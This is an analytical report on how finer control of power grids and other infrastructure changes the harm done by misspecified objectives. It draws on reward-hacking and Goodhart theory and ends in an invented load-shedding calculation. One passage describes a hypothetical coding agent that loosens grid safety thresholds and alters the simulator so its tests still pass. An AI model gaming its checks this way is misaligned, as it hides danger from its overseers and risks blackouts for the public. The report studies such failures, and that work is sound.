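# Fine-Grained Control and Misspecified Objectives in Autonomous Infrastructure

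## What finer control and a wrong objective are

Computers now run much of the equipment that delivers electricity and water and directs road traffic, and over the past two decades they have become able to control smaller parts of it. An operator short of power once had to black out a neighbourhood, but can now use remotely switched meters to black out one house. This precision is useful when the control system has the right goal, but goals written for machines are often slightly wrong. It is then unclear whether precision makes the error more harmful, and whether it puts the harm on fewer people.

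### The control loop

Engineers describe automatic control as a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the parts of this loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and computes a command. An **actuator** then changes the world. NIST's examples are valves, breakers, switches and motors, but this report also uses the word for software commands that have an effect, such as API calls (instructions that one program sends to another). The sensor then takes a new reading and the loop repeats.

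Some systems run open-loop, such as a traffic signal on a fixed timer, which follows its settings whatever the traffic does. A signal wired to a detector in the road responds to the cars. In manual mode, people do the whole job. Loops can also be nested, with a supervisory loop supplying the set points for the loops beneath it. A town's pumps may therefore hold their pressures perfectly while the program that chooses those pressures has the wrong objective, which is the kind of error at issue here.

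### How finely a controller can act

**Actuation granularity** is the size of the smallest unit of space or time that a controller can act on separately. In electricity, operators can carry out **load shedding**, the practice of deliberately cutting off some customers to protect the rest of the system, at different spatial scales. An operator who opens the breakers at a substation cuts power to a whole district. A **feeder** is a local power line that serves hundreds or thousands of customers, and was traditionally the smallest unit an operator could switch off. South Africa's state utility, Eskom, cuts power at peak hours in areas where illegal connections overload the equipment. Creamer Media's *New smart meter led strategy unveiled to tackle load reduction scourge* (2025) reported that these cuts affected 1.6 million households on 971 feeders, or about 1,650 households per feeder. Utilities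 can also divide a feeder. KUT (2021), a public radio station in Austin, Texas, reported that the city's utility could use a "sectionalizer" to split a circuit of 100 homes into two of 50.

A smart meter with a remote switch narrows the unit of control to one household, and the last step is a single appliance. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, described a plan for meters that would allow remote control of geysers (water heaters). **Curtailment**, which means ordering a generator to produce less than it could, can likewise range from an entire solar farm down to one family's rooftop panels.

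Control varies just as widely in time. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for control loops, and mentions control centres that poll field devices every 5 or 60 seconds. Control can be fine in space but coarse in time. T&D World, a trade magazine, described a US utility, MTEMC, that can switch single homes remotely but runs all its disconnections for customers who are moving out at 10 a.m. each day.

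Controllers also differ in how finely they can set the size of an action. Eskom (2024) described meters whose limit it can lower remotely from 60 amperes to 10, which is enough for lights, a television and a computer but not for a stove. If the heavy appliances stay on, the meter cuts the supply for a set period. Experimenters sometimes vary only this kind of precision but describe it as precision in general. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) illustrates "action space resolution" with a car that corrects its course every millisecond instead of every second, but its traffic experiment varied how coarsely the simulation rounded the car's acceleration.

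### Authority, numbers and autonomy

Three other properties tend to rise along with granularity, and it is easy to blame one for the effects of another.

**Control authority** is the total amount a controller can change, regardless of how finely it can divide that amount. Austin's sectionalizer does not change the utility's authority. The utility can still cut off the same 100 homes, but it can now do so one half at a time. A utility that installs the same kind of feeder switch it already uses on lines it could not previously control gains authority but not granularity.

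Covering the same territory with smaller units requires more actuators. The US Department of Energy (2014) counted more than 8,500 automated feeder switches and over 15 million smart meters deployed by its recovery-act projects. But device counts are a poor guide to granularity, and meter counts can be especially misleading. FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), a staff report from the US energy regulator, shows advanced meters rising from 6.7 million in 2007 (4.7% of all US meters) to 128.4 million in 2023 (76.8%). Meters qualify for this count based on how often they record and report usage. They don't need a switch, so an unknown share of the 128.4 million can measure a home's hourly usage but cannot turn off its power.

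Autonomy is distinct from both granularity and control authority. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines it as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and grades it in six levels from none to full. The paper grades an agent's causal impact, or efficacy, on a separate scale that combines how much the agent can change with the kind of environment it acts in, which may be simulated, reachable only through human intermediaries, or physical. Its examples of the highest level include fully autonomous controllers of critical infrastructure. Efficacy is close to control authority, and neither it nor autonomy depends on granularity. A protective relay is coarse but autonomous, since it can disconnect a whole feeder without human involvement. Control can also be fine-grained but manual. During the Texas winter storm of February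 2021, a utility team in Farmersville worked around the clock to rotate outages house by house, according to *Farmersville Utilities & Public Works*, an account by Tantalus, the company whose metering system the town used.

Utilities usually change several of these things at once. A city that moves from feeder switches to smart meters gets smaller units of control, thousands more devices, and software to choose among them. It may also be able to cut off customers it could not easily reach before. If harm then rises, the smaller unit is only one possible cause.

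The same terms apply to **AI agents**, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools. The tools are the agent's actuators, and a **permission** is an authorisation to use one. Fineness of control and authority are easy to confuse here too. An agent with permission to change one customer's tariff has fine control and little authority. If it has a separate permission for every customer, its control is just as fine, but it has authority over all the customers' tariffs.

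### The wrong objective

The people responsible for a power grid want many things from it, including reliable supply, low cost, safety, and some fairness in who bears the shortages. The **true objective** is what they want, all things considered. Nobody can program that directly, so the controller gets a **proxy objective**, a measurable goal that takes its place. **Value misspecification** is a difference between the two.

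Some differences between a proxy and the true objective are harmless. Let T(a) be how well an action a serves the true objective, and P(a) its score on the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference T(a) − P(a) the proxy gap. A proxy that scores every action ten points too low has a gap of ten for every action, but it still ranks the best action highest. Problems start when the proxy ranks actions in a different order from the true objective, which is how Wang and colleagues define misspecification.

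Whether the proxy and the true objective rank actions differently can depend on which actions are available, and finer control changes which are available. Suppose a load-shedding program ignores medical need. If every feeder has a similar share of residents who rely on electrical medical equipment, the omission doesn't change the ranking of feeders. If the program ranks single households instead, the same omission can put a home with an oxygen machine first in line to lose power. **Reward hacking** is when a controller scores well on the proxy in a way that does badly on the true objective.

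Pan and colleagues sort misspecifications into three types, which they built into simulated controllers for traffic and three other tasks. All three types have counterparts in real infrastructure.

A *wrong weight* means that the proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. A plan for Cordova, Alaska, an isolated grid with about 1,900 customer meters, shows how such an error could arise. *Design of Resilient Electric Distribution Systems for Remote Communities* (Panwar, Hovsapian and colleagues, 2021) ranks customers in four groups for switching by meter. Group A contains the hospital, the airport and the fire station. Group B contains commercial customers that count as critical from May to September, group C contains "medically sensitive" homes, and group D contains flexible homes and businesses. The grouping is preliminary, operators can change it, and it may well be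 right. But if the townspeople would put a patient at home ahead of a seasonal business in July, the ranking has a wrong weight, and switching by meter would carry that error to individual houses.

With a *wrong measure*, which Pan and colleagues call ontological misspecification, the proxy is meant to capture the right thing but measures it badly. Their example is a traffic controller that uses average speed as a stand-in for commuting time. Prepaid smart meters in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh are a real case. They were meant to cut off households that had not paid, but the system acted on the recorded balance. Power Line's *UPPCL to offer one-time relief to prepaid smart meter consumers after disconnections* (2026) describes a softened version of the rule, in which a household that cleared half its debt got three days of supply, once only, and then lost power again automatically unless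 its balance had turned positive. Residents of Noida and Ghaziabad told the news site ThePrint that their meters sometimes showed a negative balance after they had paid. About 8.3 million of the state's 8.65 million smart meters were prepaid, according to KNN India, a business news service. After complaints, the state gave up prepaid mode, as Business Today's *UP smart meter rules changed* (2026) reported, and barred disconnections during the current billing cycle. A fixed rule and an unreliable balance are enough to cut off a household that has paid, even though nothing in this system searched for a loophole.

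A proxy has a *narrow scope* when it measures the right quantity in too few places or over too short a time. Pan and colleagues imagine a city that monitors only its highways because monitoring every road would cost too much. The controller keeps the highways moving by pushing congestion onto unmonitored local streets.

### Three claims and the case against them

The worry about precision is really three claims, and each can be true or false without the others. When the objective is wrong, finer control:

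1. raises the total loss (the loss claim);
2. concentrates the loss on fewer people or places (the concentration claim);
3. makes the harm faster, or harder to notice (the detection claim).

**Concentration of harm** is the degree to which a total loss falls on a few people, regardless of how large the loss is.

The detection claim rests on everyday observations about switching. Before MTEMC had remote switches, its crews disconnected homes one by one through the business day, so a resident at the door could object to a mistaken order and the utility could call off the rest. With remote switches, a mistaken list that runs at 10 a.m. takes effect everywhere at once. AARP's *Smart-Grid and Smart-Meter Technology*, a policy statement from the American organisation for older people, raises the concern that utilities may be allowed to disconnect a home remotely without warning. A dark street also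 draws more attention than one dark house. However, smart meters can report outages themselves, and the Cordova planners listed outage notification among their criteria for choosing a meter. The utility may therefore notice more easily than before when a household loses power, provided that somebody checks whether the disconnections it ordered were right.

The opposing claim is that precision reduces harm, because it lets an operator keep the hospital's power on and cut power to fewer people. This is reasonable, because a controller that can switch every house separately can still switch all the houses on a feeder together, so it keeps every option a coarse controller has. With the right objective, its best plan cannot be worse than the best coarse one.

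Coarse control also harms people. South Africa's feeder cuts hit households that pay their bills as well as those that don't, and in the Texas storm, neighbourhoods kept their power because they shared circuits with hospitals, The Texas Tribune (2021) reported. South Africa's electricity minister, Ramokgopa (2026), said in *Load Reduction Programme* that smart meters let the state "act with precision" against unlawful consumption. The country had installed more than 380,000 by early March 2026 and plans over six million by 2029. In Cordova, household switching would keep the hospital supplied without having to supply every other customer on its feeder, so scarce generation would go further. Tantalus reports that in Farmersville vulnerable people kept their power and everyone else's outages lasted two to three hours. These two examples are limited evidence so far, because the Cordova paper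 presents a design without field results and Tantalus has a product to sell.

A made-up case shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose a feeder serves 1,650 households, 1,000 of which pay their bills, and the utility wants to cut off only the other 650. If it switches off the whole feeder for four hours a day, each paying household loses 28 hours a week, for a total of 28,000 household-hours of wrongful loss. Now suppose it instead cuts off non-payers by meter, around the clock, and billing errors put 50 paying households on the list all week. Each of them loses 168 hours, for a total of 8,400 household-hours. The loss claim fails because the total is 70% lower. The concentration claim holds because the loss now falls on 50 households instead of 1,000, and each of them loses six times as much as before.

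That verdict depends on how one measures harm. Counting household-hours gives the hundredth hour without power the same weight as the first, which is implausible for a household with a refrigerator and even more so for one with a ventilator. If a full week without power is more than twenty times as bad as 28 hours spread over seven days, the meters have done more harm in total. Any study that reports a total loss makes a similar choice, even if the choice is unstated.

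### What each kind of evidence can contribute

With a mathematical model, researchers can prove results for every system that meets the model's assumptions, but whether a given grid meets them has to be checked separately. In simulation experiments, they can vary granularity while holding authority, autonomy and the objective fixed, which hardly any utility will do with real customers, but the harm is simulated too. Optimisation studies compute the best plan under a stated objective, sometimes with data from a real network, so they can show exactly who would lose power if an operator followed the plan.

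Records from deployed systems cover people who suffered real losses, but they are also where granularity is hardest to separate from authority, numbers and autonomy. Utilities mostly record what they already measure, so a harm that is missing from the proxy may also be missing from the records. Tests of AI agents can add or remove one permission at a time, but only in staged settings. Incident reports describe real damage, but companies and victims choose which incidents to publish, so a collection of reports cannot show how often such incidents happen.

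## Mathematical models of a wrong objective under finer control

Most mathematical arguments about precision start from the fact that a fine controller can do everything a coarse one can. They differ in their assumptions about the errors in the objective.

### More options under the same objective

Let C be the set of actions available to a coarse controller and F the set available to a fine one, where every action in C is also in F. Suppose each controller picks the action with the highest proxy score. The fine controller's best proxy score cannot be lower than the coarse one's, because it can always pick the same action. If the proxy equals the true objective, finer control therefore cannot lower the true score.

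With a wrong proxy, the true score can move either way. Write c for the coarse controller's choice and f for the fine controller's choice, and recall that the proxy gap is the true score minus the proxy score. Then:

T(f) − T(c) = [P(f) − P(c)] + [gap(f) − gap(c)]

The first bracket is never negative. Finer control therefore does harm exactly when the gap falls by more than the proxy score rises.

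A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a small gain in proxy score can come with a large loss in true score. Three options have true scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy gives 60% weight to the true score and 40% to an irrelevant quality that the third option has in abundance, so the proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The paper uses the example to show how strong optimisation can settle on a rare bad output, but it also applies to nested sets of options. A controller with only the first two options picks the first, with a true score of 0.9. Adding the third option raises the best proxy score by 0.02 and lowers the true score by 0.5. If the added option instead had a true score of 0.95 and an irrelevant score of 0.3, its proxy score would be 0.69, the controller would pick it, and the true score would rise by 0.05. Both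 changes add one option, but only in the first does the proxy rank the added option above a better one.

If the proxy never differs from the true score by more than e, finer control can therefore lower the true score by at most 2e.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter test for a proxy, calling it hackable on a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) if it ranks any two of them in the opposite order from the true objective. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner but 1 each in the proxy. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, but the owner would prefer the kitchen. If the robot could only clean the whole house or nothing, the same proxy would rank its options correctly. Finer control that adds policies and keeps the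 existing ones can therefore make an unhackable proxy hackable, but it can't make a hackable proxy unhackable, because the two policies ranked in the wrong order are still in the set.

A hackable proxy does not always cause harm, though. The robot gets its highest proxy score by cleaning all three rooms, which is also what the owner most wants. The proxy's wrong ranking causes trouble only if the robot can't clean all three, for example because the kitchen takes as long as the other two rooms together and the robot has time only for the kitchen or the other two.

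Skalse and colleagues also prove two general results. The first is that if a controller may choose at random with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or one of the two gives every policy the same score. The second is that some informative unhackable proxy always exists on a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the second result by adding a technical condition that rules out a degenerate case. Whether a set of policies is finite is unrelated to how fine the control is. A million on-off meters allow only a finite number of fixed switching plans, while the first result already applies to a single breaker that a computer may open with any probability. The second result also guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, which may not be the one in use.

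### When a controller cannot use its extra options

The guarantee for a correct objective holds only if the controller finds the best action in its set, which it may not do if it predicts the effects of actions wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory of reward hacking to controllers that have the right objective but plan with a wrong model of their environment. On large sets of policies, such a model almost always ranks some pair of policies wrongly, and even on finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy do not guarantee a safe model. A utility with the right objective but an outdated map of its network could therefore do worse with finer switches. It could also do worse by choosing actions whose benefits it has overestimated. The next section gives the calculation.

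Controllers that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, have a further problem, because more actions take longer to explore. *Mix&Match* (2018) trained agents in DeepMind Lab, a 3D game environment whose controls for turning and looking up or down allow up to 1,025 values. Agents restricted to nine actions learned faster than agents with the large action set but ended up performing worse. *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) gives the usual explanation that coarse actions help exploration and make early training less noisy, while finer ones reduce the final error. Researchers often combine the two. *Growing Action Spaces* (2019) starts training with a few actions and then moves to larger sets, each containing the one before. *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation* (2026) uses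 the same technique, raising the resolution in four stages to train a navigation system with 504 actions.

Control frequency has a similar effect. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues, 2020) lowers a controller's frequency by making it repeat each action for a fixed number of steps, and finds that the frequency affects both the best achievable performance and how well an algorithm learns to reach it. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), the highest frequency tested gave the best results in two simulated walking tasks, so faster control is not always harder to learn.

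These experiments measure learning speed, and none of them tests a grid controller with a wrong objective. If the objective were wrong, poor learning might protect people, because a controller that cannot find the action with the highest proxy score may also miss the harmful one. In *Mix&Match*, agents with many actions overtook the others as training went on, so this protection might be temporary.

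The sets are not always nested. A controller that acts every two minutes cannot copy one that acts every three minutes, although one that acts every minute can copy both. Rounding actions, as Pan and colleagues did in their traffic experiment, gives nested sets only if the finer rounding allows every value that the coarser rounding allows.

### An objective that leaves things out

The nested-set argument allows any error in the proxy, so it does not show who would be harmed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches more specific conclusions by studying one kind of error, an objective that omits some of the things people want.

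In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something people value. True utility rises with every attribute. A shared resource constraint limits how high the attributes can go together, and each attribute has a minimum. A robot gradually changes the state to maximize a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

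They prove in Theorem 1 that if the state converges, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly to free some of the shared resource, then spend that resource on a mentioned attribute. This would raise the proxy score, so the state would not yet have converged.

This might be harmless, since the minimum could be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it is not. For every level of true utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be compact, which means that the set is closed and every attribute is bounded within it. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives true utility below any given level, provided that an unmentioned attribute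 can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this result does not hold for some incomplete proxy and some path of optimisation.

The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, it holds if each attribute's value per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Without diminishing returns, the robot may be able to trade one attribute for another forever without changing the total value. This happens, for example, if there are two attributes and each unit of either is worth one point and uses one unit of resource.

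Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with an online platform whose true utility is the sum of its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes may add up to at most 100, so the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero, and that the platform starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the robot shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, the total climbs to 20 and then falls to 14.1, when no diversity or well-being is left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the outcome for every pair of attributes the proxy could include, and each pair eventually left the platform worse off than at the start.

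### Reading the attributes as households

This model has no variable for granularity. The robot can lower any one attribute while raising any other, so the model assumes the finest possible control. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not discuss households or hours, so applying their theorems to either is an interpretation. In that interpretation, each attribute is the supply one household receives, and the proxy counts only some of the households, which is the narrow-scope error from the introduction.

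A feeder switch adds a constraint that the model lacks, because every household on the feeder must receive the same supply. The controller therefore cannot take power from an omitted household and give it to a counted one on the same switch, and Theorem 1 depends on that step.

The platform's numbers can show the size of the effect if the four attributes are treated as the supplies of four households. The proxy counts households 1 and 2 and omits households 3 and 4. Under coarse control, household 1 shares a switch with household 3, and household 2 shares one with household 4. The controller's best plan under the proxy gives every household 5 units, which is also the best plan overall. With separate switches, the controller gives households 1 and 2 about 7.07 units each and gives households 3 and 4 nothing, because the omitted households had been supplied only through the switches they shared.

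The omission may be partly justified, though. Perhaps households 3 and 4 are holiday homes, and the people responsible for the grid value supply to them at only a fraction of supply to the others. The true score then depends on that fraction:

| Value of a unit for households 3 and 4, compared with 1 and 2 | True score, shared switches | True score, separate switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
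| 0.41 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 14.1 |

In this example, finer control does harm overall when the omitted households matter more than about 41% as much as the counted ones, and does good when they matter less. In both cases, the omitted households bear the whole reduction and are cut off completely.

Two details of the example would differ between real networks. The first is which households share a switch. If households 1 and 2 were on one switch and 3 and 4 on the other, the coarse controller would also cut off 3 and 4 entirely, and finer control would change nothing. A proxy that neglects a whole district does the same damage with feeder switches as with finer ones. The second detail is the constraint on squares, which makes uneven plans wasteful. If the four supplies only had to add up to 20, and all the households mattered equally, the total would be 20 with either kind of switch.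 Finer control would concentrate the loss on two households without increasing it. Whether that counts as more harm is the same question raised earlier about counting household-hours.

Attributes could also represent hours of the day. If a controller could set supply separately for each hour, and its proxy counted only supply during the evening peak, it would cut supply at other times to the minimum.

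On either reading, the minimum depends on control authority, not granularity. A household omitted from the objective would keep its lights on if the controller could only impose Eskom's 10-ampere limit, but would lose power if the controller could also disconnect the home.

Finer control can also support a remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot holds constant every attribute the proxy omits, and the proxy values the others correctly, any gain in proxy utility is an equal gain in true utility. A switch for one patient's home makes it easier to hold that patient's supply constant. But someone must first know that the patient is there, and the problem arose because the objective left the patient out.

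### How fast the system may change

People can also correct an objective while the system runs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a human observe the state at regular intervals and either switch the robot off or give it a new proxy. Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of an attribute the proxy doesn't mention for a tiny gain in one it does, so the human's safest move is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which gives up an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for a mentioned one.

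An efficient robot can safely optimize a proxy for a while if the human builds the proxy from the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. Within some distance of the present state, every gain in that proxy is also a gain in true utility. Farther away, different attributes may matter most, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Proposition 4 relates the robot's speed to how often the human must intervene. If the robot changes the state at a rate below ε and the human intervenes every δ units of time, the state can move at most ε × δ between corrections. Improvement is guaranteed as long as that distance stays inside the safe region. A system that changes the world ten times as fast therefore needs corrections ten times as often to keep the same guarantee.

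The risk depends on the total change between corrections, not on how often the controller acts. A controller that makes a tiny adjustment every second may change the system less in an hour than an operator who opens one large breaker. MTEMC's daily batch of disconnections is coarse in time but can make a large change at once. Finer timing is therefore risky only when it lets the system change more before someone checks it.

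The proposition guarantees improvement under the limit, but exceeding the limit does not necessarily cause harm. The guarantee also requires a human to replace the proxy with the right one every time, which would be difficult for a utility that learns of a billing error through complaints.

### How much a designer must specify

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take the omission as given. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer must put into an objective to make it safe for a very capable agent. They consider objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, and an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

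They define catastrophe by comparison with two benchmarks. The "contemporary value" is the best result available from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, and they treat it as the situation before anyone deploys the AI. The "primordial value" is the best result that a fully informed agent achieves when it optimises an objective unrelated to the designer's. They have in mind cases where the two values are far apart. For example, an untrained robot making random movements falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two values.

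Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × divergence

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The theorem uses the most attainable outcome. The divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, here the safety threshold and a number slightly above the primordial value. The divergence grows as the primordial value approaches zero.

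The two are multiplied because the agent may be unable to reach a given good outcome, so the designer has to describe a list of alternatives. The list gets longer as each outcome becomes less attainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

The size of the result depends heavily on both factors. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the comparison number is 0.01, and the most attainable outcome has a probability of one in a million. The divergence is then about 2.3 bits and the minimum about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which any utility could supply. The prohibitive figures arise only when the probabilities are much smaller and, in particular, when a wrongly aimed optimiser has almost no chance of reaching an acceptable outcome by luck.

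One of their examples is a power grid. A utility uses a coding agent to maintain the grid's software, and rewards it for keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so the outage count falls. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. The grid now looks more reliable but is closer to a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be safer because it would struggle to get any code change accepted.

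In this hypothetical example, the harm comes from the agent's permission to change both the safety thresholds and the test that would reveal the change. The outcome would be much the same whether the agent could adjust thresholds one sensor at a time or only all together. The resulting blackout would also spread across the grid rather than affect only a few homes.

The theorem does not isolate the effect of granularity, so it gives no clearer support to the worry about precision. A finer controller has more policies to choose from, and attainability is the best probability over all of them, so it can only stay the same or rise. If it rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the first factor of the bound falls from 1,000 to 100. That change alone would lower the minimum information a designer must supply, because an agent with more options can more often reach the first good outcome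 on the list. But the other factor may change too, because a larger set of policies can alter the primordial value, and with it the divergence, in either direction. The information actually needed may also be far above the minimum.

The theorem also makes demanding assumptions. It requires the rewards of different outcomes to be statistically independent, so that knowing the value of one gives no information about any other. This does not hold on a real grid, where two days that differ only in whether a street lost power at 3:00 or 3:01 are almost equally good. The theorem also assumes that whether an agent can attain an outcome is unrelated to how good that outcome is, but engineers install protective relays to put some bad outcomes out of reach.

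Marklund and colleagues partly relax the first assumption. They sort outcomes into groups, with rewards identical within a group and independent across groups. The designer then needs to describe groups instead of single outcomes, and the bound uses the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this may not help much. If the environment is deterministic and all outcomes in a group are attainable in the same circumstances, a group is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it.

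The result depends mostly on that last condition. An operator could hardly produce one particular day on which a hospital keeps its power, with every household's consumption fixed to the watt, but can almost always produce some day on which the hospital keeps its power. For objectives that group outcomes in this way, the attainability factor could be close to one. The paper describes its version of grouping as extreme and leaves more realistic versions to later work.

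They also prove that limited capability can be useful. For any limit on information, however small, some proxy within that limit can beat the contemporary value if the agent optimises it gently enough. Optimising gently means penalising the agent for moving away from a mixture of the best uninformed policies, and the result requires that those policies sometimes differ in true value. Coarse switches instead limit a controller by removing options, so the theorem does not show that coarseness has the same benefit. Their other remedy is to keep updating the objective as the agent works, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's human does.

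### More actuators to check

A third model concerns the number of actuators. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that an agent's work has at least one aspect of quality to check for each tool and one for each interacting pair of tools, and that a fixed fraction of all pairs interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 aspects and 100 tools give 5,050. A team that can check five aspects per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

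For a grid, the result depends on how many pairs of meters affect each other. Meters in different towns rarely do. If each meter interacts with only a few neighbours, the number of aspects grows in proportion to the number of meters, and a budget that grows at the same rate can keep up. Wang and Huang's assumption of a fixed fraction excludes this case.

They also conclude that reward hacking grows worse without limit as coverage falls, but this does not follow from their model. In the model, the agent neglects unchecked aspects because checked ones earn extra reward. If nobody checked anything, no aspect would earn extra reward, and the agent would divide its effort exactly as its principal wants. Distortion therefore cannot simply increase with the unchecked share. The result about coverage still holds. It is relevant to the detection claim because a utility with many interacting devices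 may be unable to check them all, but it concerns the number of devices, which is a poor guide to granularity.

### Large errors in the tail

The 2e limit on damage is useful only if the largest error is small. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is partly about large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimising a proxy depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error's distribution). They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

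Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop earlier work's assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They model optimisation as selecting only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. Suppose first that the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. The true score then keeps rising with the threshold. If the goal has a variance of 4 and an unrelated error has a variance of 1, each extra point of proxy score comes with about 0.8 extra points of true score. Yet the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the selected options shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. They call this case benign. A utility that finds no correlation among its top-ranked households therefore cannot conclude from this that its proxy has become harmful.

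A heavy tail, in which extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, can reverse the result. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and the average true score of the selected options falls towards zero. A somewhat lighter tail makes it fall faster. With a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, their limiting formula gives an average of about 0.01 for one tail and 0.001 for a lighter one, compared with 1 for options chosen at random. When the error is independent of the goal, however, heavier tails are worse, so judging a proxy requires knowing where the errors occur as well as the shape of the tail.

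A common safeguard in AI training also depends on how heavy the tail of the error distribution is. Developers who train a language model on a learned measure of human approval usually add a penalty for diverging from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that with light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty can raise true utility without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, some models earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed. This is reassuring for those models, but it isn't evidence about errors in a utility company's billing records.

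Finer control matters in these results because having more options can raise the threshold, moving the best proxy score further into the tail. In infrastructure this rise has a limit, because no household can lose more than 24 hours of supply in a day. The theorems assume a threshold that keeps rising, so they indicate the direction of the effect but not the final result.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful, because that would require a mathematical statement of the true goal. Its argument concerns general-purpose AI, where the goal is to satisfy human preferences at large. A utility has an easier task, since it can check whether a household on the disconnection list has really failed to pay. Rare errors are still hard to find this way. When an error affects one household in 10,000,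 a random check of 1,000 will miss it about nine times out of ten. If the error makes that household look like the best one to cut off, a controller that ranks all 10,000 will put it first.

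## A worked calculation of who loses power

This section uses an invented city to calculate how finer switches change the effects of a wrong objective. The city has 100,000 households, with 1,000 on each of 100 feeders. During a shortage, every household is using 1 kilowatt and the utility must cut 10 megawatts, so 10,000 households have to lose power. One household in a hundred depends on electrical medical equipment. An outage does 100 units of harm to each of these households and 1 unit to any other.

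The utility's program has no data on medical equipment. It weights each household by how much electricity the household bought over the past year, and the dependent households happened to buy 1% less than the rest. They get a weight of 0.99, everyone else gets 1, and the program picks the cuts with the lowest total weight.

One in a hundred is a cautious share. *Power outages can threaten the lives of medical device users* (Dean and Asmussen, 2026) analysed a US survey of nearly 18,500 homes. More than 2,600 of them reported medical devices, though that count covers a wide range of equipment. According to the US health department, HHS, more than 4.5 million people on Medicare rely on powered equipment or certain essential care services.

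The harm ratio of 100 is harder to defend. Most home medical devices have batteries that last 3 to 8 hours, according to Dean and Asmussen, so the ratio suits a long outage better than a short one. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* links even one-hour outages to more hospital admissions among older Americans, but admissions after outages were lower in counties where more people used medical equipment. County averages can't show what happened to the equipment users. With a ratio of 10 instead of 100, the totals below would be smaller but in the same order.

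### Five ways to cut 10 megawatts

| How the utility chooses | Dependent households cut off | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten feeders at random | about 100 | 19,900 |
| Ten feeders by the wrong weights | about 155 | about 25,000 |
| Single households by correct weights | 0 | 10,000 |
| Single households by the wrong weights | 1,000 | 109,000 |
| Single households at random | about 100 | 19,900 |

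Ten randomly chosen feeders serve 10,000 households, about 100 of them dependent. Those 100 suffer 10,000 units of harm in total, and the other 9,900 suffer one unit each.

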